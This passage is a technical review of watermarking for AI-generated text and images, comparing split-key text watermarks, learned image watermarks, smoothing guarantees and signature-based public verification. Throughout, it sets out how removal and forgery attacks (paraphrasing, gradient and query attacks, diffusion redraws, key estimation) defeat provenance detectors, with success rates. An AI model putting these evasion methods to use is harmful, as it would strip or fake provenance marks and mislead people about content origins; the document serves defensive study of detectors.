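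Meta's version, TextSeal, has two keys and tosses a fair coin for each token to decide which to use. If the provider publishes one key, a text of *n* tokens has a public score *A* and a private score *B*:

*A* = *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ and *B* = *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ.

The public detector tests *A* alone. The provider tests the fused score, ½*A* + ½*B*, and then the imbalance,

*T* = *A* − *B* = (*a*₁ − *b*₁) + (*a*₂ − *b*₂) + … + (*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ).

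If nobody has used the public key to alter the text, the two keys are interchangeable, and each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The provider can therefore flip the sign of each difference at random, add them up again, and repeat this 50,000 times to see how large an imbalance arises by chance. If *k* of the new sums are at or below *T*, the p-value for removal is (1 + *k*)/50,001. For forgery, the provider counts the sums at or above *T* instead. In a text with ten differences of equal size, all negative, only one of the 1,024 possible sign patterns gives a total that low.

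The provider runs the fused test first. If it finds no watermark, the provider checks whether the public score is suspiciously low, which suggests removal. If it finds a watermark, the provider checks whether the public score is suspiciously high, which suggests forgery. Each test has a false positive rate of one in 1,000, so an unmarked text has about a two in 1,000 chance of triggering one of them. The coin has to be fair, because sending more tokens to one key would raise that key's score without any tampering.

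### What a public text detector gives an attacker

Milis and colleagues first measured the attacks with every key published. They tested removal on 1,000 watermarked answers from a language model and forgery on 1,000 answers written by people. In each attack, either a smaller language model rephrases the whole text or a program replaces some of the words. White-box access here means that the attacker sees the score of every token.

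| Attack | Watermark | No-box | Yes or no | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | TextSeal's method, two keys | 82% | 93% | 99.5% |
| Removal by editing 10% of words | TextSeal's method, two keys | 7% | 8% | 98% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | TextSeal's method, two keys | 0.1% | 0.3% | 6% |
| Forgery by editing 10% of words | TextSeal's method, two keys | 0.1% | 0.1% | 48% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | Maryland, one key | 0.4% | 1.1% | 79% |

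The highest forgery rate, 79%, is for Maryland, an older watermark that favours a random list of tokens at each step. Its only key was public, and splitting the watermark between a public and a private key is meant to reduce the risk of forgery this creates.

A yes-or-no answer helped attackers remove the watermark because they could see when to stop. They tried increasingly free paraphrases and kept the first one the detector didn't flag, which changed the text less than a single blind attempt. The answer barely helped forgers, who never got more than 1.1% of texts accepted. Showing a p-value for the whole text would be much riskier, because an attacker can submit the text with and without a word and work out that word's score from the difference.

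### Attacks on the public half

The team then published only one of TextSeal's two keys. Attackers who used it to edit 20% of the words got 99.9% of marked texts past the public detector and 99% past the fused test. But the imbalance test caught nearly all of these, and only 3% passed as untouched, compared with 27% when attackers edited as many words blindly. The public key did help attackers who edited only 10% of the words, with 32% of removals passing both private tests, compared with 7% without a detector.

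Forgeries with 20% of the words edited passed the public detector 99% of the time and both private tests 19% of the time. Editing 40% of the words created such a large imbalance that no forgeries passed both private tests.

These attackers pushed the public score as far as they could. A more careful attacker who knows about the imbalance test stops some way past the public threshold. The public detector flags a text when its p-value is below 0.001. The table shows how often attackers got past both private tests when they overshot that value by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000. In the word-edit attacks, they could change up to 20% of the words.

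| Attack | No detector | Overshoot of 10 | Overshoot of 100 | Overshoot of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 80.7% | 88.1% | 94.9% | 98.7% |
| Removal by word edits | 25.6% | 8.8% | 30.7% | 0.6% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | near 0% | 3.2% | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Forgery by word edits | near 0% | 40.8% | 44.7% | 28.8% |

A rough model shows why stopping in between works. Suppose that both scores follow a bell curve and are 7 for a marked text, measured in standard deviations above their averages for unmarked text. With false positive rates of one in 1,000, the fused test finds a watermark if the two scores add up to more than 4.4, and the imbalance test flags a text if they differ by more than 4.4. An attacker who lowers only the public score has to bring it to −2.6 to defeat the fused test, but the scores then differ by 9.6, so the imbalance test flags the text. A blind attacker,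 who weakens both scores equally, has to bring each below 2.2. An attacker with the public key can evade both tests by weakening the text blindly until the private score is just under 4.4, then using the key to lower the public score to zero.

A forger can't control the private score, which in unmarked text is as likely to be below zero as above. The best strategy is to raise the public score to 4.4. The forgery then passes both tests if the private score is positive, because the sum of the two scores is above 4.4 and the difference is below it, and fails both if the private score is negative. In this model no forger can succeed more than half the time, and the highest measured success rate is 44.7%.

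The provider can lower the limit by making the fused test stricter. At a false positive rate of one in a million, the sum has to exceed 6.7, and the forger's best chance falls to about 12%. The provider would then miss more genuine marks that editing has weakened.

### Whether the liability is bounded

Milis and colleagues conclude that releasing half of the watermark creates a liability that is "real but bounded", and that detection could therefore be public. For removal, their figures mostly support this. The public key raised the success rate from 80.7% to 98.7%, but an attacker with no detector reached 99.1% by rephrasing with a different language model, Gemma 3. That rephrasing changed the text somewhat more, with a distortion score of 0.079 compared with 0.057. The public key therefore mainly helps attackers who want to keep a text close to the original.

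The results for forgery are much less reassuring, because the public key raised the success rate from almost nothing to 44.7%. These forgeries passed both the public detector and the provider's private tests, so the private key could not clear someone falsely accused over such a text. The public detector accepted 99.9% of the forgeries in that experiment, so even those the provider could expose would first have circulated with a positive result. The team also measured the bound only against the attacks it tried.

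The conclusion is more convincing for a service that answers only yes or no. Forgery success stayed near chance, and word edits guided by the answers removed the watermark less often than blind edits with the same limit. The imbalance test never flagged a text, because the answers don't show which words to change, so the edits weaken both keys alike. The protection came from the fused score, which is harder to defeat than the public score.

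The team also tried to detect blind rephrasing by giving the public key a more fragile signal, so that heavy editing would unbalance the scores. Instead, in texts of about 300 tokens, the share of rephrased texts that passed both tests rose from 75% to 90%, because the fused score lost half of its signal more quickly.

### From words to pixels

Splitting the watermark weakens public detection even when nobody attacks. In text, the public detector missed 9% of unedited watermarked answers, while the fused test missed 1.7%. In an image, the two signals together must stay within the same visibility limit as a single watermark. An equal split gives each signal half the energy (3 dB less), or 71% of the strength. If the whole watermark would score 10 standard deviations above unmarked images, each half scores about 7.1. The provider loses nothing, because the two independent scores combine to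 give 10 again. But if a user's edits then halve every score, the fused score of 5 still passes a threshold set for one false positive in a million, about 4.75, while the public score of about 3.5 does not.

Adding two real watermarks to an image lowers its quality about as much as adding two unrelated patterns would. Agarwal, Asnani and Collomosse (2026), in *Signpost Watermarking*, tested pairs of existing watermarks in the same images. The PSNR was 46.3 dB with Microsoft's InvisMark alone, 45.8 dB with another system, ZOETROPE, alone, and 42.5 dB with both, slightly below the 43.0 dB expected from two unrelated patterns.

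Some pairs interfered badly. The bit accuracy of Adobe's TrustMark-P fell from 99.6% to 72.3% when ZOETROPE was added on top of it. Agarwal and colleagues trained a new watermark to coexist with others, and adding it on top of them lowered their accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. The new watermark is a signpost of the kind the European code allows. A provider could use similar training to keep the two halves of a split watermark from damaging each other.

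*Asymmetric Optical Image Watermarking* (Yang, 2026) describes the image system closest to a split key and tests it on 877 images in a computer simulation of optical hardware. The system writes a public, digitally signed message into one band of spatial frequencies and a secret pattern into the next. An attacker can overwrite the public band without touching the private one. The private detector found 99.8% of its marks in unedited images and 95.9% after WebP compression.

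However, that version uses a different secret pattern for each image and uses the public message to work out which one to look for, so an attacker who makes the message unreadable also disables the private detector. Yang also tested a fixed secret pattern, which avoids this problem, but an attacker might recover it by averaging many marked images. Yang relies on the signature for security and treats the private pattern as supporting evidence.

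The sign-flip test would work better for image watermarks if the provider draws both patterns from the same random source and adds them at equal strength, which makes them interchangeable, as TextSeal's keys are. If two trained networks add the marks instead, blur might weaken one mark more than the other and make an honest user's picture look tampered with. The provider would then have to measure the usual imbalance on many edited pictures and flag only pictures with a larger imbalance.

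Attackers have finer control over pixels than over words. Replacing a word makes the public score jump and may spoil the sentence, but an attacker can make thousands of invisible adjustments to a picture. Someone with the public detector's weights could stop at almost exactly the score that gives the best chance of passing both tests. Yes-or-no answers are also more useful for images, because an attacker can use them to estimate a direction in which to change the picture as well as to decide when to stop. The near-zero forgery rate for yes-or-no access to a text detector is therefore unlikely to hold for images.

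Splitting also does little against attackers who copy a complete mark from one picture to another, since the copy contains both signals in their normal proportions. Milis and colleagues found the same problem when attackers learned the text watermark from a collection of marked texts. The attackers forged most texts without unbalancing the keys when *r* depended on the two preceding tokens, but succeeded at most 3% of the time when it depended on three.

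### Looking for traces of removal

The imbalance test also misses attackers who have a generative model redraw the picture, because redrawing weakens both signals. A provider can instead look for traces of the redrawing. Evennou and Kijak (2026), in *The Forensic Cost of Watermark Removal*, trained a classifier to recognise pictures that have been through a removal attack. A platform would run the classifier on pictures in which it finds no watermark. This works with any watermark, whether or not it is split between two keys.

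They marked 5,000 photographs with TrustMark and Video Seal and applied four attacks. DiffPure and CtrlRegen redraw the picture with a diffusion model, and SANA-VAE encodes and rebuilds it with an autoencoder. WMForger, the attack by Souček and colleagues, follows the gradient of a network trained to give clean pictures higher scores. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for TrustMark and the second is for Video Seal.

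| Attack | Watermark removed | Traces found, 1% false positives | Traces found, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 98%, 83% | 68%, 69% | 25%, 25% |
| SANA-VAE | 79%, 100% | 90%, 87% | 40%, 34% |
| CtrlRegen | 98%, 100% | 89%, 87% | 43%, 37% |
| WMForger | 98%, 100% | 99.8%, 99.8% | 82%, 80% |

Evennou and Kijak argue that attacks which leave few traces are also less reliable at removing the watermark. This is true of DiffPure on Video Seal but not on TrustMark. On TrustMark, DiffPure removed 98% of the watermarks, and the classifier, at the stricter setting, found traces in only a quarter of the pictures. At least 72% of the attacked TrustMark pictures therefore passed both the watermark check and the classifier.

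A false positive rate of one in 1,000 is also high for a large platform. Among a million pictures, the classifier would wrongly flag about 1,000. If another 1,000 had been processed with WMForger, it would find about 800 of them, so most of the pictures it flagged would be false positives. Evennou and Kijak recommend the classifier for watching a few prominent accounts, or for choosing pictures that a person should examine. It seems to distinguish removal from ordinary AI generation, as it flagged only one of 1,000 pictures from the image generator FLUX.1.

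The classifier is weaker against attacks it hasn't seen. When the researchers left DiffPure out of the training, an attacked picture scored higher than a clean one only 77% of the time (chance is 50%). The figure for WMForger was still 99%. The tests covered only watermarks added to finished pictures, at 256 × 256 pixels.

JPEG compression, moderate blur and resizing after the attack hid few of the traces, and noise hid them well only when it visibly damaged the picture. An attacker who can query the classifier could evade it more effectively by searching for a small change that gets the image labelled "clean", just as with a watermark detector. Evennou and Kijak therefore advise keeping the classifier's weights private and restricting who can use it.

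## Detectors built to resist small changes

Query limits, private detectors and split keys restrict what an attacker can learn. A provider can also try to build a detector that small changes don't fool, even if the attacker knows how it works. This requires making marked pictures pass the threshold by a wider margin or making the detector's score change less when a picture is slightly altered.

No detector of this kind can resist every change as large as the watermark itself. The unmarked original doesn't trigger the detector, so restoring it removes the watermark, and this changes the picture by exactly as much as the embedder did. If the embedder adds a watermark at 42 dB, there is therefore always a change of 42 dB that removes it, and the embedder's own change forges it on the original.

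There is also a trade-off between resisting removal and resisting forgery. Somewhere on the straight line from the original image to the watermarked one, the detector's output switches from no to yes. If it switches halfway, undoing half of the embedder's change removes the watermark, and adding half of that change to the original forges it, both at 48 dB. Lowering the detection threshold moves the switch closer to the original, which makes removal harder and forgery easier.

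### Training on attacked pictures

In adversarial training, a program attacks the networks while they are still learning. For each batch of marked pictures, it runs a gradient attack on the current decoder, then adjusts the networks so that they read the attacked pictures correctly. The aim is to minimise the average of

max ℓ(*D*(*x* + *δ*), *w*) over all *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *r*,

where *D* is the decoder, *w* is the payload, ℓ measures the decoding error and *r* limits the size of the attack. The program can only approximate the maximum, because its attack finds a harmful change but not necessarily the worst one. A network can therefore learn to withstand the training attack and still fail against a better one.

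The training also makes the detector less accurate or the watermark more visible, as Gowal and colleagues warn. In *Decoupling Defense Strategies for Robust Image Watermarking*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained the embedder and decoder of MBRS, a learned watermark, together against several kinds of attack. MBRS became more robust, but its decoder read only about 94% of the bits correctly in unattacked pictures. They explain that the training distorts the decoder's boundaries between payloads.

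*Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) warns that robust training can also leak the identity of the user whose watermark a picture carries. The paper groups the patterns that HiDDeN added for four users into clusters, one for each user's secret watermark. An attacker who can sort pictures by user could collect several from one person and try to copy that person's watermark.

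### AdvMark

Chen and colleagues' system, AdvMark, avoids most of the loss of accuracy by changing the images instead of the decoder's decision boundaries. It starts from a trained copy of MBRS and has two stages.

The first stage mainly trains the embedder. The program attacks each batch of marked pictures, changing each pixel by up to 20 grey levels to try to make half of the bits wrong. It then adjusts the embedder so that the payload survives. After ten rounds, it updates the decoder once, but only if the decoder still reads fewer than 95% of the bits in the attacked pictures. The embedder learns to place pictures further from the decoder's boundaries. Because those boundaries hardly move, the decoder can still read unattacked pictures.

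The second stage adjusts the pixels of each marked picture directly, for up to ten rounds. It makes the payload survive JPEG compression, noise, blur, brightness changes and redrawing by a diffusion model, and stops if the PSNR falls to 36 dB. It leaves out gradient attacks, because optimising a picture against them requires second derivatives, which take too much computing time and memory.

The second stage could undo the protection from the first, so it penalises any drift from the first-stage picture. If that picture withstands every change up to length *α*, and the second stage moves it by *d*, the result still withstands every change up to *α* − *d*. Chen and colleagues measured *α* = 0.012 and *d* = 0.007, which guarantees resistance to changes up to 0.005, and found that the pictures withstood changes up to 0.010. But the guarantee holds only if the measured *α* is correct, and that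 measurement appears to rest on attacks that failed.

The table shows the share of payload bits the decoder read correctly in photographs with 30-bit payloads. WEvade, the gradient attack by Jiang, Zhang and Gong, is meant to bring that share to about 50%.

| System | PSNR of the watermark | After JPEG | After WEvade | After a diffusion redraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBRS, weaker watermark | 38.0 dB | 87% | 72% | 60% |
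| MBRS, normal watermark | 32.1 dB | 98% | 82% | 70% |
| MBRS, stronger watermark | 28.1 dB | 100% | 89% | 78% |
| AdvMark, first stage only | 36.7 dB | 88% | 99% | 54% |
| AdvMark, second stage only | 34.7 dB | 100% | 50% | 88% |
| AdvMark, both stages | 37.0 dB | 99% | 98% | 87% |

The three versions of MBRS show how much more visible a watermark becomes when a provider strengthens it to gain robustness. AdvMark resists WEvade better than the strongest version does, while changing the picture only about a third as much. AdvMark's two stages serve different purposes, since neither provides both kinds of protection alone.

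A 30-bit payload needs a 93% match for a false positive rate of one in a million. At that threshold, the average AdvMark picture would still be detected after WEvade but not after a diffusion redraw. With 100-bit payloads in pictures of 256 × 256 pixels, the decoder read 93% of the bits after a redraw, well above the 74% it would need for the same false positive rate.

The result against WEvade is less conclusive than it looks. A watermark at 37 dB changes pixels by about 3.6 grey levels on average. If the test attack could change each pixel by up to 20 levels, as in training, that limit would almost always have allowed it to restore the original image, so a successful change almost always existed and the attack failed to find it. If the test used a much smaller limit, it doesn't show what a slightly larger change would do. In the original WEvade tests, adversarial training forced the attack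 to make larger changes but didn't reduce its success rate.

WEvade's query version evades detection by design, so the only informative result is how much it damages the picture. Chen and colleagues report that against AdvMark it causes a heavy loss of quality, about 15 dB. After another attack, which trained a surrogate classifier on marked pictures, the decoder still read every bit. The surrogate recognised AdvMark's pictures only 65% of the time, so its gradient was probably a poor guide for the attack.

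### The goal for SynthID

For SynthID, Gowal and colleagues found it sufficient to use adversarial training to make the detector robust against attackers with limited information, such as black-box access, and limited computing power. This fits their goal of making black-box attacks too expensive at scale, rather than stopping an attacker who has the weights.

SynthID's developers test it against white-box attacks, because a detector that withstands those should also withstand attackers who know less. Their automated benchmark includes attacks found by red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. They also made sure that SynthID withstands weak attacks that redraw the image with models anyone can download, such as autoencoders.

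Gowal and colleagues give priority to threats that the embedder can address, because published pictures keep the watermark they received. AdvMark fits this priority, but adjusting every picture makes users wait longer. Gowal and colleagues want watermarking to add less than 10% to the time it takes to generate content. Chen and colleagues call AdvMark's overhead acceptable, but they tested pictures no larger than 256 × 256 pixels.

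### A guaranteed radius

A better attack can always overturn the results of adversarial training. Randomised smoothing instead gives a guarantee that covers attacks nobody has invented yet. The provider adds random noise to many copies of the picture, runs the detector on each copy, and reports the most common answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of *σ* at every pixel and the most common answer comes up with probability *p*, no change shorter than

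*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the average at which a bell curve has a share *p* of its area to the left. It is 0 for *p* = 50%, 1 for 84% and 2 for 97.7%.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and the attacker's change moves the whole cloud. The worst case for the provider is a straight boundary perpendicular to that change. If the centre of the cloud is *t* standard deviations from the boundary, a share *p* = Φ(*t*) of the copies gets the original answer. The attacker has to move the cloud by *tσ*, the radius in the formula, before the copies are evenly split. Any other boundary with the same *p* would require at least as large a move.

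*Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to watermarks. Two of WEvade's three designers co-wrote the paper. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything, including the decoder's weights, the payload and the smoothing procedure, so it would also hold for a published detector.

Three ways of combining the noisy copies were tested. One takes a majority vote on each bit, and another treats the positions of the 1s in the payload as a set of labels. The third, which worked best, computes the bit accuracy of every copy and reports the median. Voting on each bit gives a weaker guarantee because the guarantee must allow for an attacker flipping all the fragile bits with the same change.

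With the median, the guarantee comes from sorting the bit accuracies of the copies. If *σ* = 0.1 and a provider wants protection from removal by changes of length up to 0.2, or two standard deviations, the guaranteed minimum is the bit accuracy that about 97.7% of the copies exceed. With 10,000 copies, this is roughly the 228th lowest value, or slightly lower to allow for sampling error. If this minimum is at or above the threshold, no change of up to that length can remove the watermark. For forgery, the provider checks that the 228th highest value for an unmarked picture is below the threshold.

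Jiang and colleagues tested a 30-bit HiDDeN watermark on 1,000 marked pictures from each of three image generators and on unmarked photographs. Training the networks on noisy pictures improved the guarantees without making the watermark noticeably more visible. Too little noise in the smoothing step gave small guarantees, while too much prevented the decoder from reading the payload.

Smoothing also helped against attacks outside the guarantee. Under the strongest JPEG compression tested, the ordinary detector missed a quarter of the marked pictures and the smoothed one missed almost none. A query attack needed larger changes to remove the watermark against the smoothed detector, and couldn't forge it at the normal threshold of 83%. The team also wrote an attack that imitates the smoothing. In each step, it adds 100 samples of noise, picks the one that gives the median bit accuracy, and follows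 the gradient from there. Even against this attack, the smoothed detector made fewer errors than the ordinary one once the changes exceeded a certain size.

### How the radius compares with real attacks

The number of noisy copies limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies give the same answer, the provider can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that *p* is at least 99.93%, and Φ⁻¹ of that is about 3.2. With *σ* = 0.1, the radius therefore cannot exceed 0.32. Using a million copies would raise this limit by only about 36%.

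The table compares the limit with changes reported for attacks, scaled to a colour picture of 128 × 128 pixels, the size Jiang and colleagues used. It assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Change | Length | PSNR | Average change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest radius that 10,000 copies can guarantee | 0.32 | 57 dB | 0.4 grey levels |
| LiBRA on Stable Signature | 2.8 | 38 dB | 3 grey levels |
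| HiDDeN's own watermark, in Chen and colleagues' tests | 6.8 | 30 dB | 8 grey levels |
| DeMark | 8.3 | 28.5 dB | 10 grey levels |
| Redrawing with a diffusion model | 18 | 22 dB | 21 grey levels |

The paper doesn't state the scale of the pixel values. If they run from −1 to 1, the guarantee covers changes only half as large, at 63 dB.

In either case, the guarantee rules out only the faintest attacks. LiBRA's changes are nearly nine times the largest possible radius but are still hard to see. The guarantee also doesn't protect against crops, rotations or redrawing, because these change pixel values by far more than the radius even when the picture looks much the same.

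The guarantee is weaker still for larger pictures. A radius of 0.32 spread over a colour picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels allows a change of only about a twentieth of a grey level per pixel, or 75 dB. A provider could return to 57 dB by averaging each block of 8 × 8 pixels into one before adding the noise, because averaging shortens any change by a factor of at least eight, but the watermark would have to survive the averaging.

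Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Google's tools handle about a million verification requests a day, so using 10,000 copies per request would require ten billion detector runs a day. Jiang and colleagues used only 100 copies when they tested actual attacks, because their computing resources were limited.

A provider could also prepare the picture before publishing it. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) does this for perceptual hashes, short fingerprints used to recognise copies of a picture. It changes the reference picture imperceptibly so that noisy comparisons match more reliably, which raises *p* and with it the radius. A watermark provider could do much the same, as AdvMark's second stage does for other attacks. The number of copies would still limit the radius to 3.2*σ*, so the guarantee would cover changes as large as LiBRA's only if the picture also tolerated more noise.

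### Broken Arrows and its cones

Another approach is to use a detector simple enough to analyse on paper. Teddy Furon and Patrick Bas designed Broken Arrows, a zero-bit watermark, for the second BOWS contest and described it in their 2008 paper *Broken Arrows*.

The detector first applies a public wavelet transform, which splits the picture into coarse and fine detail. It then takes the inner product of the result with *M* secret directions, which gives a list of numbers, *r*. In the space of these lists, the key also defines a set of secret axes, each a vector *k* of length 1. The detector computes

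cos *θ* = |*r* · *k*| / ‖*r*‖

for each axis and reports a watermark if the angle *θ* to any of them is small enough. The absolute value means that *r* can point along an axis or in the opposite direction, so each axis has a double cone around it, like an hourglass. To mark a picture, the embedder chooses the nearest cone and pushes *r* as far inside it as the visibility limit allows.

If the lists from unmarked pictures are equally likely to point in any direction, the false positive rate for one double cone is the share of all directions that it covers:

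P = 1 − *I*(cos² *θ*; 1/2, (*M* − 1)/2),

where *I* is the regularised incomplete beta function, a standard function in statistics, and *θ* is now the cone's half-angle. With several cones, the total rate is at most P times the number of cones.

In three dimensions, the formula reduces to 1 − cos *θ*, so a double cone with a half-angle of 62° covers 53% of all directions. In 128 dimensions, the same angle covers only about one direction in 50 million, because nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to any one axis. Fifty such cones therefore give a false positive rate of at most one in a million. A provider can calculate this rate without testing a million unmarked pictures, although it should check that the lists from unmarked pictures are equally likely to point in any direction.

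The cone alone doesn't make a detector robust. *Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces* (2021) uses the same double cone and formula, but a neural network produces the list of numbers. Kinakh and colleagues defeated a watermark of this kind by attacking the network, without knowing the key. In Broken Arrows, the list comes from inner products with nearly perpendicular directions, so a small change to the picture can't cause a much larger change in the list.

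### Broken Arrows against Video Seal and TrustMark

In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, Gesny and Giboulot compared Broken Arrows with two learned watermarks. They used each system to mark 200 photographs of 1024 × 1024 pixels at exactly 42 dB, and set every detector to a false positive rate of one in a million. Their version of Broken Arrows had 128 secret directions and 50 cones.

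They also built cone detectors for Video Seal and TrustMark. In these, the list *r* is the decoder's unrounded outputs, and the axis is the payload written as +1s and −1s and scaled to length 1. The three systems therefore differ mainly in how they turn pixels into a list of numbers. All the attacks tried to remove the watermark.

In the white-box test, a 250-step gradient attack removed the Video Seal and TrustMark watermarks at nearly 60 dB, with a change about an eighth the size of the watermark. For Broken Arrows, Gesny and Giboulot gave the attacker the key and used a formula for the best attack, which succeeded on every picture only at around 40 dB. They attribute the difference to neural networks' blind spots, which come from learning from a limited number of pictures and are easy to find using gradients.

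They call the formula optimal, but it can't be quite optimal, because restoring the original image would remove the watermark at 42 dB. Broken Arrows must therefore be somewhat weaker than the 40 dB figure suggests.

Broken Arrows was also harder to attack with black-box access, and this result doesn't depend on that formula. The attacker had 2,000 yes-or-no queries per picture and searched only the lowest 1.25% of frequencies. To succeed on every picture, the attacker needed a change nearly 15 dB larger for Broken Arrows than for the learned systems, or more than five times as large.

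This surprised Gesny and Giboulot, because the attack works best on roughly linear detectors like Broken Arrows. They found that the search starts from more heavily damaged pictures with Broken Arrows than with Video Seal, and that this worse start slows the rest of the search. They suspect that the irregular shape of a neural network's boundary makes it easier to find a good starting point.

In the third test, the attacker couldn't use the detector and relied on a substitute measure to guide or stop the attack. WMForger, the attack by Souček and colleagues, was the most effective attack on TrustMark, worked less well on Video Seal, and had no effect on Broken Arrows. Another attack shrinks the picture to 512 × 512 pixels, rebuilds it with an autoencoder, and replaces the marked picture patch by patch with the rebuilt one. This removes the medium-scale detail where Broken Arrows puts much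 of its signal. Broken Arrows was the most secure of the three against attacks that kept the picture at 35 dB or better, and Video Seal was more secure against attacks that did more damage.

In the last test, the attacker had no feedback. Among ordinary edits that change pixel values, only JPEG compression at a very low quality setting of 5 had any effect. Redrawing with a diffusion model worked equally well on all three systems, while the autoencoder again worked better against Broken Arrows. Every successful attack reduced image quality to 30 dB or lower. Video Seal was the most robust by a small margin, and TrustMark was the weakest.

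Moving the Broken Arrows signal into coarser detail would protect it better from autoencoders, but the watermark would then leave more visible flaws.

Gesny and Giboulot did not test crops, rotations or other geometric edits. *Towards transformation-resilient provenance detection of digital media* (2020) says that Broken Arrows has no robustness to these edits, so an attacker might only need to rotate the picture slightly. Gesny and Giboulot argue that a provider could add this robustness to any system by dividing the picture into patches or realigning it before detection. They tested neither method, so it's unclear how much of the advantage would remain.

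### When many pictures share a key

The comparison also gave every picture its own random key, which a real provider can't easily do. A detector that didn't know which of a million keys to look for would have to try them all, and each key adds another chance of a false positive. To keep the total false positive rate at one in a million, each cone's half-angle would have to shrink from 62° to about 53°, which would leave marked pictures with a smaller margin.

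Using one key for all pictures makes the key easier to manage but also easier to estimate than using a different key for each. In *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes*, Bas and Furon calculated how hard it would be to guess a working key for the contest version of Broken Arrows, which had 30 cones in 256 dimensions. The guess doesn't have to be exact, because a cone with a slightly different axis still detects most marked pictures. Even so, finding one working axis by chance would take about 2³⁵ guesses, and finding all 30 would take more than 2¹⁰⁵⁰. The software generated the key from a 128-bit seed, and guessing that seed would be easier than finding all 30 axes but still infeasible.

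This protection fails when the attacker has several pictures marked with the same key. The embedder pushes all their lists towards an axis or its opposite, so the lists vary most along that axis, and a standard calculation finds the direction of greatest variation. In Bas and Furon's simulations with a single axis, about a dozen marked pictures were enough to greatly reduce the effective key length. Contestants had already found security flaws in the later stages of the contest, when they could study many pictures marked with the same key, according to *Better security levels for broken arrows* (2010).

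The security of the key also depends on how the embedder moves lists into the cone. Broken Arrows pushes them close to the axis, which reveals the axis's position sooner. Another method moves them parallel to the axis once they are inside the cone. Bas and Furon found that this method makes the key harder to guess and also withstands random noise better.

Publishing a Broken Arrows detector would reveal the key, because the detector needs the secret directions and axes to work. The white-box test suggests that removing the watermark would still require a relatively large change to the image. But forgery would be easy, because anyone with the key can push an unmarked photograph into a cone just as the provider's embedder does.

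## Public verification by cryptographic signature

Broken Arrows uses the same key to mark pictures and to check them. Cryptographers solved this problem for written messages half a century ago, with signatures that are made with one key and checked with another. Similarly, with an ideal public detector, anyone could check a picture but only the holder of a secret key could mark one. The mark would also survive ordinary editing. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, the "ultimate goal" of research in this area is a watermark that anyone can detect but only authorised parties can embed.

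### Signed metadata

A signature scheme uses a secret key and a matching public key. The signer combines the secret key with a message to compute a signature, a string of a few hundred bits or more. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature belongs to that exact message. Someone who has the public key and many signed messages still can't sign a new one, because an attack would take about 2¹²⁸ steps at the usual security level.

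Under C2PA, the industry standard behind Content Credentials, software that creates or edits a picture attaches a signed record of the picture's history, called a manifest. The manifest contains a hash, a short string computed from the picture's data. Changing a single bit of the picture changes the hash, so a manifest moved to another picture fails verification. Anyone can verify a manifest without asking the company that made the picture.

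Signed metadata therefore has the first two properties of an ideal detector but not the third, since a screenshot or re-save strips it. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, call it trivial to detach the manifest. C2PA also allows "soft binding", which uses a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture to recover a lost manifest, but this link is only as reliable as the watermark or fingerprint.

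Fairoze and colleagues, who include Sven Gowal of the SynthID team, first show how to move the signature into the pixels. The signer halves every colour value, rounds down, and signs a hash of the results, then stores the signature in the lowest bit of each original value. For example, a value of 201 becomes 200 to store a 0 or stays at 201 to store a 1, and both give 100 when halved and rounded down. Storing the signature therefore doesn't change what the signer signed. No value changes by more than one level, so the PSNR is at least 48 dB.

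This version needs no metadata, but JPEG compression scrambles the lowest bits and destroys the signature. *ZK-WAGON* (2025) also uses the lowest bits, to hide a proof of which model made a picture, so it probably has the same weakness.

### Signing a description of the picture

A signature stored in a learned watermark can survive ordinary edits, but adding the watermark changes the pixels, so a signature on the original pixels no longer matches. Fairoze and colleagues therefore sign a description of the picture. The description comes from a robust embedding, a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and gives similar lists for pictures that look alike.

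To mark a picture *x*, the provider computes its description *e*, signs *e* with the secret key to get the signature *σ*, and hides both *σ* and *e* in the picture as the payload of an ordinary watermark. To check a picture, anyone can decode the payload and use the public key to confirm that *σ* is a valid signature of *e*. They then compute the picture's description and check that it is close to *e*. The picture has to carry *e* because editing changes the description slightly, and the signature is valid only for the exact numbers the provider signed.

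Comparing the descriptions prevents someone from copying the payload to an unrelated picture. The main system in *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (2026) lacks this step. It hides a complete signature in a video, and the signature verified on 993 of 1,000 clips. But the signature covers only the hidden message and not the surrounding pixels, so it would remain valid if someone copied it to another video.

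Fairoze and colleagues define robustness for a chosen set of edits, such as crops and compression. For every picture *x* and every edit *T* in the set, they require

P(Detect(*pk*, *T*(Mark(*sk*, *x*))) = yes) ≥ 1 − *ε*,

where *sk* is the secret key, *pk* is the public key and *ε* is a small error rate.

For unforgeability, the attacker has everything except the secret key, including the weights of all the networks, and can ask the provider to mark any pictures. Call the submitted pictures *X*, and let Γ(*X*) contain every version of them that the chosen edits can produce. The scheme is unforgeable if

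P(the attacker finds *x*\* outside Γ(*X*) with Detect(*pk*, *x*\*) = yes) ≤ *ε*.

The exception for edited versions is necessary. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content, considers a stricter definition that counts any watermarked content as a forgery unless the model output it verbatim. Under that definition, a cropped copy that still passed detection would be a forgery, so no robust watermark could meet it.

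Fairoze and colleagues prove that their scheme meets both definitions if it has a secure signature, a watermark that can hold *σ* and *e*, and a description for which nobody can find a collision. A collision is two pictures that have similar descriptions although neither is an edited version of the other. The description also has to tolerate the small change that the watermark makes to the picture. The scheme survives only the edits that both the watermark and the description survive.

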